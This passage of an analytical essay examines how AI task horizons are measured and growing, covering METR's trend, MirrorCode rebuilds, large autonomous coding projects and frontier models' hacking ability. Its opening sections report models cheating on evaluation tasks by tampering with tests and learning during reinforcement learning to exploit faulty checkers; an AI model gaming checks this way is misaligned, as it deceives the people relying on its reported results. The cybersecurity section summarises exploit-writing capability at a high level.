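METR has to choose whether to count a cheating run as a failure, leave it out, or accept its passing score. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 32-hour tasks, of which three succeed without cheating, three fail and four cheat. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if they are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. With a typical slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, the corresponding 50% horizons would be about 12, 32 and 85 hours. The curve is so shallow that a difference of 40 percentage points in success rate corresponds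 to a sevenfold difference in the horizon.

The effect on GPT-5.6 Sol was larger still. METR obtained values of 11.3, 71 and over 270 hours, depending on how it treated the model's cheating. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which would be more than 16 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. TH1.1 is reliable only up to 16 hours, so the two higher values also depend on extending the fitted curve to tasks much longer than most in the suite.

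Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants the work done, because a model that tampers with the tests has not repaired the program. But it can understate the model's ability, since some of those runs might have succeeded if the model had not cheated. Leaving the runs out assumes that the model would have succeeded as often on them as on the others, which probably overstates its ability if models cheat mostly when they are stuck.

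Reasoning models can also learn to cheat during training, because reinforcement learning rewards an attempt that exploits a fault in the checker just as it rewards an honest one. A model with a lot of this training could get better at software and at exploiting faulty tests, and its raw score would reflect both.

### How far the human timings can be trusted

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human completion times come from a very small and biased group of METR's peers. METR describes them as contracted professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Such people may well be faster than the average programmer. METR also has only a few successful attempts for many tasks.

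A bias that is the same for every task would change the horizons but not their rate of growth. If typical programmers needed twice as long as METR's contractors on every task, every model's horizon would double, and the doubling time would stay the same. A bias that differs between short and long tasks would be more damaging because it could distort the growth rate too.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such errors matter. METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or an estimate. Including the uncertainty in these times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people multiplied or divided the horizons by 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task looks quicker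 than it is when only successful attempts are timed.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the reanalysis supports the trend more than any particular horizon. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones, and the true growth would be faster than METR's figure. The reanalysis also tests only the human times, so it would not show whether the tasks unusually suit AI models.

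### Other kinds of work

METR compared domains in July 2025, when its software horizons were around 100 minutes, using existing benchmarks and published scores. For many benchmarks it had only an overall score, which is not enough to determine both the horizon and the slope of the curve. It therefore assumed a slope of 0.6, the average in its own suite, and found the horizon that would produce the observed score.

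For example, suppose half the tasks in a benchmark take one minute, half take four minutes, and a model scores 50%. A horizon of two minutes fits, because it predicts success rates of about 65% on the short tasks and 35% on the long ones, which average to 50%. When METR applied this shortcut to its own suite, the results were within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%.

These were the main results:

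| Kind of work | 50% horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar, about two years behind |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | measured by a different method | doubled about every 20 months |

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But the domains with similar growth provide little independent evidence of transfer, because mathematics, programming and science questions all have answers that a program can check, and developers could have trained for each of them. Growth was slower for Tesla's driving system, but that system is not a general-purpose language model, so the result is weak evidence about how far reasoning training carries over.

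The time horizon was also not meaningful for some kinds of work. Models answered questions about long videos about as accurately as questions about short ones, probably because both take about the same number of steps. The price of a freelance programming job was not significantly related to whether o1 could do it, which surprised METR because the jobs resembled tasks in its own suite.

The computer-use estimate was among the least certain. METR had no success rates for individual OSWorld tasks and had to assume the slope. OSWorld's developers had found that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures, so a fairly narrow weakness may have kept the horizon short.

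Scores on the longer OSWorld 2.0 tasks allow a rough update. In autumn 2026, published results showed leading models fully completing 31 to 44% of these tasks, which have a median length of 1.6 hours. Treating every task as if it had the median length, a shortcut METR uses, gives horizons of about 40 to 75 minutes, compared with about two minutes in March 2025. Horizons for computer use therefore seem to have grown about as fast as those for software, and to have remained some 30 to 60 times shorter, despite the many copied websites developers had bought. These numbers are very approximate, because OSWorld 2.0 has different tasks from those behind the earlier figure, and task length is a poor guide to how hard agents find them.

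### Why growth was faster after 2024

At about the same time, developers trained models to reason, trained them to carry out software work, let them generate far more text before answering, and improved their scaffolds. METR's data can rule out scaffolds as the main cause, at least for the first part of the period.

When METR prepared TH1.1, it replaced its own evaluation software, Vivaria, with Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. It tested some models in both:

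| Model and tasks | Vivaria, minutes | Inspect, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, TH1.1 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, TH1.1 | 56 | 57 |
| o3, TH1.1 | 116 | 119 |
| o3, old suite | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, old suite | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, old suite | 289 | 270 |

GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria on the old tasks, so the software had some effect. But o3's horizon on the new tasks was about 20 times GPT-4o's in either system. These results don't fit Marcus's suggestion that scaffolds and code interpreters explain much of the rise. His suggestion is harder to dismiss for the newest models, because METR now chooses among several scaffolds, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

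The effect of run-time compute is harder to separate from that of training. More compute would not have helped the older models much, whereas reasoning models learned in training to use it. The extra compute is therefore part of how reasoning training works, rather than a rival explanation for the growth in autonomy.

A series of OpenAI models provides better evidence about training. SemiAnalysis reported that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all started from the base model of GPT-4o. Their approximate horizons were five minutes for GPT-4o, 40 minutes for o1, two hours for o3 and three and a half hours for GPT-5. If the report is right, OpenAI doubled the horizon more than five times without new pre-training.

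The first three of those doublings came with o1. OpenAI had trained it to reason, but it seemed to struggle with tools in METR's standard scaffold, which suggests that it had little practice as an agent. Reasoning training alone may have lengthened the horizon about eightfold. This would be transfer from problems with short answers to jobs of many steps, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much programming the training contained. If it contained a lot, o1 may have got better at long programming jobs by practising short ones, which wouldn't imply much about work outside software.

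The two and a half doublings after o1 are easier to attribute to direct training. OpenAI trained o3 to use tools, and in 2025 developers were buying environments in which models could practise whole software tasks. But developers were also extending the training on mathematics and short programming problems, so some of the later growth could have come from that training.

Kwa and colleagues thought the longer horizons came mainly from greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. GPT-4 often repeated an action that had already failed, while o1 rarely did. Training on mathematics could teach a model to notice an error and try something else, but skill with tools is more likely to come from practice with tools. If so, both reasoning training and direct training contributed to the longer horizons.

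Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in three measures of AI progress, mostly covering programming and mathematics. It notes that developers have explicitly targeted both fields and that programs can check the answers. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve without external tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working without tools. A general improvement in reasoning should have helped there too, so the result favours direct training as the explanation. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models appeared, too little to detect a modest change in the trend.

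Reinforcement learning could also have produced a temporary burst of growth, whatever the training tasks were. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of developers' computing budgets, so they could increase it much faster than their total spending. Once it takes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 doesn't yet show the slowdown this argument predicts.

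The evidence suggests that training after pre-training is the main cause of the faster growth. Reasoning training probably accounts for much of the first jump, and direct training for an increasing share of the growth since then. To measure these shares, a developer would have to train the same base model with and without software environments and publish the time horizons of both versions.

### Tasks that resemble the training

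METR's tasks resemble the environments that developers build, in that both have clear instructions and results that a program can score. Witkin lists other differences from real work that METR acknowledges. The tasks do not involve other people or agents, few of them limit resources such as money, and a mistake seldom has serious consequences. A model could improve quickly on such tasks and much more slowly at an ordinary software job.

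METR accepts most of this. In its comparison of domains, it conceded that developers can easily raise benchmark scores through reinforcement learning, because benchmark tasks usually cost little to run and grade. It expects benchmarks to be easier for models than real work in the same field, even if no test items leak into training. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result and not just whether it passed the tests. It has responded by looking for the same trend in other domains and adding more open-ended tasks, on which models remain weaker when the work calls for judgement.

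METR did not know whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates. If real tasks are always 20 times harder, then with a doubling time of 3.6 months, progress on them is a little over 15 months behind progress on benchmarks. If progress on real tasks is slower, the gap keeps widening, and the trend on METR's chart is a poor guide to progress on useful work.

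OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some evidence from real work. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were more successful on the longer tasks in October than they had been in March on tasks half as long, so their horizon must have more than doubled in seven months.

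A curve like METR's, fitted to the October figures, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, nearly 20 times shorter than the working week in TH2. Some of the difference comes from whose times are used, since an expert who knows a project can be much quicker than METR's contractors. The same fit gives a doubling time of about five months, or three to four months if the slope is set to METR's usual 0.6. These doubling times are more consistent with a roughly constant gap than with stagnation on real tasks, but they rest on two success rates in each of two months.

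In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from the 80% horizon. He estimates this horizon at about nine minutes for tasks inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

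Naam's comparison is more relevant to anyone who needs reliable work, and it shows that treating METR's horizons as the length of job a company can hand over would be misleading. But four months is a short period from which to infer a lasting difference in growth, and the change since March at the 50% level looks faster. Even if progress on real work kept pace with progress on METR's suite, transfer might not be the cause. OpenAI's researchers do much of their work in code, with experiments and tests that a program can score, so the company can build training environments from that work too.

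## Very large software projects with automatic checks

Reasoning models have done their longest jobs on software projects where a program can check the whole result quickly and cheaply. Some of these jobs would take a person months, whereas on METR's general suite the best models reach tasks that take a person about a working week. These results could mean models are good at long projects in general, or only that these projects suit them unusually well.

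### Rebuilding a program from the outside

In June 2026, Epoch AI and METR released MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. The model gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It has no internet access.

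The agent might begin by trying out the original program. With a calendar program, for example, it could ask for February 1900 to see whether the program treats 1900 as a leap year. It then writes its own version, runs the example tests and fixes the code that fails them. It can repeat this as often as its budget allows.

When the agent submits its version, a grader runs hundreds or thousands of tests and compares each output with the original program's. The agent solves the task only if every output matches exactly. On average, the agent can't see 34% of the tests, so it can't pass by storing the right answer to each test in a table. The grader also runs the new program where the original isn't available, so the agent can't submit a program that secretly calls the original. When Epoch AI told agents to try to cheat, none of them succeeded with the current setup.

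Many coding benchmarks limit computing to $1–$10 per attempt, even for work that would take a person weeks. MirrorCode's limits are far higher. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, with no human help.

### What the models could rebuild

The programs range from small utilities to software with tens of thousands of lines of code. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, gives about 16,000 lines for gotree, which processes evolutionary trees, and 61,000 for pkl, Apple's language for configuration files. He also lists qsv_select at 87,000, but it only selects and reorders the columns of a table. Most of those lines probably belong to the larger toolkit it comes from, so line count can be a poor guide to the size of the job.

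Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score at release, solving 56% of tasks. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reports scores of 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and completed only simpler programs. When models failed a task, they still typically passed at least 90% of its tests.

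Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions still failed one of 2,001 tests, an unusual case in a rarely used command, so they don't count as solutions. Across all the models, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run above 99%.

The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest programs, but the MirrorCode paper, as Clark quotes it, counts one of them, pkl, among the successes. The paper also describes gotree as successfully rebuilt despite the failed test, so calling pkl a success may not mean that it passed every test either.

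The models had the most trouble with ruff, which checks and formats Python code. They also struggled with a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email. Part of the reason may be that the output had to match the original program's exactly. A mathematics program, for example, can write the same answer in several equivalent ways, and an agent may have to work out the original's method to predict which one it will print.

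The programs are open source, so models have probably seen much of the original code in pre-training. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs without such signs and failed to rebuild some with them. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs, uses fewer programming languages and has different limits on time and computing, so newer models' scores there cannot be compared with the results in the paper.

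### A C compiler and a port of Bun

Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work in parallel to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. They produced roughly 100,000 lines of code at a cost of about $20,000. The compiler could compile Linux, but the programs it produced ran inefficiently.

Ryan Greenblatt calls this work almost entirely autonomous in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). Carlini left the compiler's code to Claude, but he built the tests and the system that kept the agents working. His help was especially important when the agents started trying to compile Linux, because they all ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then split up the problem by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the Linux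 files, so that each agent could look for faults in a different small group of files.

The other project moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. People had already done the design work, and the working Zig code showed how everything fit together. The speed of the port therefore doesn't show that a model could have designed Bun. It also doesn't show how much of the work the model could have done without supervision.

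Single projects are also poor evidence of how often such work fails, because people are more likely to publicise successes. Vals AI's *Code Migration* tests models on many porting tasks, including from the old business language COBOL to Java. GPT-6 Astra scored 67.7% at about $44 per test, and Claude Opus 5 scored 57.5% at about $61. Models can often port a program, but they can't yet do it reliably.

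### Two ways in which cheap checking helps

Greenblatt's explanation starts with the fact that these tasks are easy and inexpensive to check. During training, the developer can use a program to score huge numbers of attempts. The model can also test its own code as it works, find mistakes and try again. Greenblatt says he had underestimated the importance of having both advantages at once.

On a large project, an agent can write a set of tests and then spend days improving its program against them. Bad decisions usually do little lasting harm, because a failed test shows that something needs fixing. Several agents can write tests separately, so one agent's misunderstanding is less likely to ruin the project.

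Small error rates add up over a long job, so it matters a great deal how many of its mistakes the agent repairs. In a simple model where any mistake left in the program ruins the job, the number of steps that the agent can complete half the time is

n ≈ 0.69 / (e × (1 − c))

where e is the share of steps with a mistake and c is the share of mistakes that it repairs. With e at 1%, the agent manages about 69 steps if it repairs nothing and 138 if it repairs half of its mistakes. Raising c from 98% to 99% also doubles n, from about 3,500 to 6,900. As c approaches 100%, smaller and smaller improvements are enough for each doubling. This is roughly why Greenblatt thinks that horizons on these tasks are already growing faster than exponentially.

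Real mistakes are less tidy than this, and an agent can repair only the ones it notices. In MirrorCode, people supplied good tests and a working original. On other projects the agent may have to write the tests itself, and models have been weaker at that. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes 90 tasks that require a model to write missing tests for real software, and reports that the top models scored below 45%.

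Some tasks are easy for a developer to grade but hard for a model to check as it works, such as a forecasting question whose outcome only the developer knows. Greenblatt's impression, which is not a measured result, is that models do much worse on these than on tasks they can check themselves, with a smaller further drop on tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, the models' success on large software projects depends more on correcting themselves than on direct training.

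### How long the horizon might be

As of March 2026, Greenblatt put the 50% horizon on such tasks at between a month and several years, assuming good scaffolding, a computing budget similar to the cost of human labour, and tasks that don't need new ideas. He estimated that this horizon was around 20 times longer than on METR's suite, and thought a gap of well over 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected a gap of about four times, and this error was one reason he moved his forecasts of AI progress earlier.

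MirrorCode allows a rough check of Greenblatt's estimate. METR had put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and 20 times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks. Epoch AI estimates that gotree, a program the next version of Claude nearly solved, would take a person between 80 and 680 working hours. That is about seven to 57 times METR's figure, so it is compatible with Greenblatt's estimate. However, one program can't establish a time horizon, and the human time is a guess.

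Greenblatt also ran his own trials with a scaffold that coordinates several agents. He gave the agents two software projects that he thought would take between three and 30 person-years, and estimates that they did between three and 12 months of useful work. One product beat or nearly beat a large closed-source program in some respects, but it fell short in others and had bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source alternative.

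Greenblatt spent one or two hours writing guidance, some of which he reused for other projects. He also had to remind the agents of their priorities, tell them to clean up their code and prompt them to continue when they treated the work as finished. The trials are good evidence that agents can keep making progress for a long time, but weaker evidence that they have a time horizon of years, because a time horizon is measured on completed tasks and the agents did only part of each project. Greenblatt doesn't identify the projects, so others can't check his estimates.

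Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon to reach years or decades by the end of 2026, but thought that the 90% horizon, which matters more to anyone who needs reliable work, would be more like hours or days. With the slope METR typically finds, the 90% horizon is about one-thirteenth as long as the 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of one working year would mean a 90% horizon of about four weeks. Greenblatt's much larger gap implies that a task's length has little to do with whether a model succeeds, and that models will sometimes fail at a day's work on one task while finishing a year's work on another. MirrorCode's results look somewhat like this, since the models nearly rebuilt gotree but did badly on other programs however long they worked.

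### Jobs that split into small pieces

A reply to Greenblatt's post offers a different explanation, using a hypothetical project with an unlimited supply of engineers, each of whom works on it for only a few days before handing it over. If the project were to rebuild an existing program, each engineer could pick a failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, write the missing part and check that nothing else had broken. The project would get done even though nobody understood all of it. If so, a job that takes one person months may need only a few days of continuous understanding.

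METR's definition makes a similar distinction, since it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks rather than a single 1,000-hour task. By that standard, some of MirrorCode's tasks may be much shorter than they look. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) made this objection, arguing that most of the programs are collections of standard functions with little overall structure. Gotree fits this description fairly well, with more than 40 commands averaging no more than 400 lines of code each.

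Carlini's compiler project also supports the objection. Sixteen agents made good progress while they had separate tests to fix, got stuck on a single large problem, and made progress again once Carlini divided it.

But easy division doesn't explain everything. Epoch AI points out that an agent without the source code has to devise a structure for the entire program. In an interpreter, for example, the part that reads the code and the part that runs it have to fit together. Ruff, a tool that checks code, consists largely of separate rules, yet it was the hardest program for the models. A team of short-term workers would also lose time learning what the previous ones had done, so dividing a project may take a lot of extra time even when it is possible in principle.

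Greenblatt accepted much of the objection. He thought it reasonably likely that the horizon would be only a few days if researchers measured it by the time each replaceable worker needs. He proposed limiting total labour to about 100 times what the job normally takes, because without a limit almost any project might eventually get done. He added that a one-week horizon on this measure would matter much more than a one-week horizon on METR's, since a company could give an agent any project that divides into week-long pieces.

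The two explanations make different predictions about jobs that take one skilled person equally long:

| Job | If cheap checking matters most | If easy division matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to divide, but the agent gets no tests and no original program | Models do much worse | Models do only a little worse |
| Hard to divide, but the agent can check its work instantly | Models still do well | Models do much worse |

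The second row is the better test, because taking away a job's automatic tests makes the job harder to divide as well. Without them, people who take over from each other would also struggle to avoid breaking earlier work. Greenblatt says that software that runs on many machines at once and software built around complex algorithms are hard to write piece by piece, so both are candidates for the second row. Researchers could also have people do the same jobs in relay, each working for a day, to measure how much harder the jobs become when divided. Neither MirrorCode nor Greenblatt's trials included such a comparison.

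### Longer work of a familiar kind

Models have probably not trained on many jobs as long as the longest in MirrorCode. Eight attempts at a single $2,600 training task would cost $20,800 and take up to 19 days. Greenblatt thinks developers generally can't afford reinforcement learning on the scale at which people use the models. If so, the models learned from shorter tasks and then worked for much longer, which is a real form of transfer.

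These results show transfer to longer work rather than to a new kind of work. Developers already train models on short programming tasks to run tests, read the errors and repair the code. If a large project mostly repeats this cycle, the model needs little more than good notes and the ability to return to them, but if the whole program has to fit together, it needs to plan on a scale that it has rarely practised. Clark sees a broader ability in the results, because the agents learned how an unfamiliar program worked just by using it. That ability would be useful well outside software, but most other things people want to understand have no manual and can't be tested thousands of times so easily.

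One limit is that agents make less progress on projects that need new ideas. Greenblatt gave his agents an AI research task that involved improving something already well optimised. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, much less than on his software projects. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were bad at choosing which ideas to pursue. Quick feedback let them see whether an idea worked, but they still had to come up with better ideas themselves.

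Code quality is another limit, because a program can pass every test and still be hard for people to maintain. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports results both with and without a judgement of whether the solution was well designed:

| Model | Solved, % | Solved with good design, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8 | 15.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5 | 29.1 |
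| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8 | 25.0 |

GPT-5.5 solved the most tasks but did worst of the three models once design counted, so models that are better at passing tests don't reliably produce better designs. The top score for well-designed solutions has since risen to 34.7%, according to Snorkel AI, which runs the benchmark. The company has a commercial interest in showing that models still need better evaluation, and judgements of design are partly a matter of taste.

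Another benchmark on Snorkel AI's site tracks code quality as a project grows. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 66 to 74% of its checkpoints on the core measure, but only 14 to 16% on the strict one. Greenblatt also found that the code in his own large projects was poor. He later developed methods that he thinks would have made most of it acceptable, so some of the problem may come from how people set up the agents.

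The cost of checking is another limit. An agent can rerun a command-line program thousands of times for almost nothing. But an AI company that changes how it trains its largest models may need an expensive training run to find out whether the change helped. An agent that succeeds by trial and error would use up the budget long before it found the answer.

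## Hacking ability in general-purpose models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was far better at hacking than the company's earlier models. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to hack, which makes hacking the main candidate for a large transfer in frontier models.

Hacking involves at least two skills. An attacker has to find a vulnerability, which is a flaw that makes a program unsafe, and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as taking control of the computer. Mythos Preview's clearest improvement was in writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, on flaws in the Firefox browser that had since been repaired. Claude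 Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control 29 more times.

In another test, they ran each model once on about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure it could cause on a scale of one to five. Claude Opus 4.6 got no higher than level three, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control, on ten targets.

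### What the developers disclose about training

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have its hacking capabilities. They attribute these to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws.

Because of the word "explicitly", Anthropic's statement could be true even if Anthropic trained the model to find and repair security flaws, which is ordinary work for a software engineer, as long as it never rewarded an exploit. Direct training would then have taught the model much of what hacking requires. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, makes a stronger claim than Anthropic does, reporting that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all.

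OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities (Pulse 2.0, *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*). It was also the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. Fortune (2026) reports that the rating was a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate attacks.

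OpenAI has disclosed less about its later models. The training sections of the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contain only general remarks about data and reasoning. OpenAI probably still trains its models for security work, because it now offers Codex Security, a product that finds and repairs flaws in customers' code. OpenAI reports that human reviewers have marked more than 70,000 of the product's findings as fixed. Records like these would be convenient training data, though OpenAI doesn't disclose whether it uses them. The hacking skills of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are therefore poor evidence of transfer, and the case for it rests mostly on Mythos Preview and Anthropic's word.

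### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Mythos Preview and confirmed its hacking ability, though the results can't show where that ability came from. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI had also built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

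In May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of the model (a version saved later in its development), which completed the network in six of ten attempts. The improvement over the earlier version could be luck, because with so few attempts, two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large, in this direction, nearly a fifth of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that GPT-5.5 completed the first network in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

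These networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no active defenders and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has gained access to them.

UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that Mythos Preview did about as well as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's short, isolated tasks, and that the larger difference appeared over long sequences of actions. This supports Anthropic's explanation, because better autonomy would help most with long attacks, whereas new security knowledge should help with short exercises too. However, the older models already did well on the easier exercises, which left Mythos Preview little room to do better.

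Better autonomy could also explain why exploit writing improved suddenly, because gains in reliability at each step compound over a long task. Raising an agent's success rate per step from 80% to 95% would make it about 30 times as likely to complete a 20-step exploit. A jump from almost no exploits to 181 is not, by itself, evidence of direct training.

### Growth compared with software

AISI also estimates time horizons for security tasks, using an 80% success rate. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

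How much better is unclear. AISI's longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, far below the 100 million AISI allowed on the simulated networks. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest.

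Before Mythos Preview, security and software horizons had grown at similar rates. AISI calculates from METR's results that the software horizon doubled every 4.2 months over roughly the same period. One would expect similar growth if hacking skill came from software skill, but developers could produce the same pattern by training models for both.

Mythos Preview fits the common trend less well. It was far above AISI's trend for security, but including it shortens the software doubling time only slightly, from 4.2 to 4.0 months. Something in its training could have helped with hacking more than with software. The difference could also come from the two sets of tasks, since neither has tasks long enough to measure the model properly.

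Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, which mostly test exploit writing, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so these companies may have found more flaws because they searched more. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.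 Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better.

### General models and models trained for security

OpenAI's own tests allow a rough comparison between direct training and general improvement. They consist of 15 simulated attacks, and a model passes one if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts.

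| Model | Attacks passed, of 15 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (trained to identify vulnerabilities) | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 |

GPT-5.3-Codex passed four more than its predecessor, so the direct training may have helped. GPT-5.5, a model for general work, did even better. OpenAI attributes its higher pass rate to persistence, which is useful in almost any long task. But OpenAI may have given GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 the same security training as GPT-5.3-Codex, in which case every model after the first row of the table had that training. The scoring also makes it easy to pass by luck, since a model that succeeds on only 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of passing.

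A comparison between companies favours Anthropic's account. Mythos Preview was better at writing exploits than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI had been training directly for security work since at least February. If Anthropic really did no such training, general improvement achieved more than a leading competitor's deliberate effort. But the two models probably differ in size and many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

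Claude Opus 5 is a counterexample. It was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at computer use, but OpenAI reports that it scored lower on ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, at 22.0% compared with 30.3%. The gap fits thezvi's suggestion that Anthropic had avoided some of the relevant training, though refusals could also have lowered Claude's score.

### Unknown flaws and familiar practice

Developers have tried to rule out that models are remembering published exploits. Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to look for flaws that nobody had reported. It found thousands that the team considers serious, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave 89% of them exactly the same severity rating as the model had.

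OpenAI had a similar worry about GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical. A model at this level can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August, and reports that Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 11.5%.

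The drop doesn't show how much the models had memorised, because ExploitBench gives partial credit and the newer test seems to count only complete success. But Astra kept a large lead on the newer flaws, so memory of published exploits can't be the main reason it beats GPT-5.6 Sol.

Like METR's private tasks, tests on unknown flaws can't rule out direct training, because practice on older flaws would also help with new ones. Astra's newer test even uses the same program as the older one.

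### A short distance from software work

Hacking is also fairly close to what developers openly train models to do. Someone looking for a vulnerability reads code, guesses how it could fail, runs the program and examines the result, which is much the same work as debugging. Pre-training helps too, because people often post solutions to popular public security exercises online.

The results are unusually easy to check, too. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors, partly because a standard tool can separate real ones from false alarms. All 112 flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 reported to Firefox were real. Easy checking helps an agent while it works, as it does on large software projects, and would make training environments for this work easier to build.

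Evidence that the gains are strongest near software comes from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI to compare Astra with its predecessor:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and devices | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long simulated attacks, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws, short tasks | 85% | 100% |
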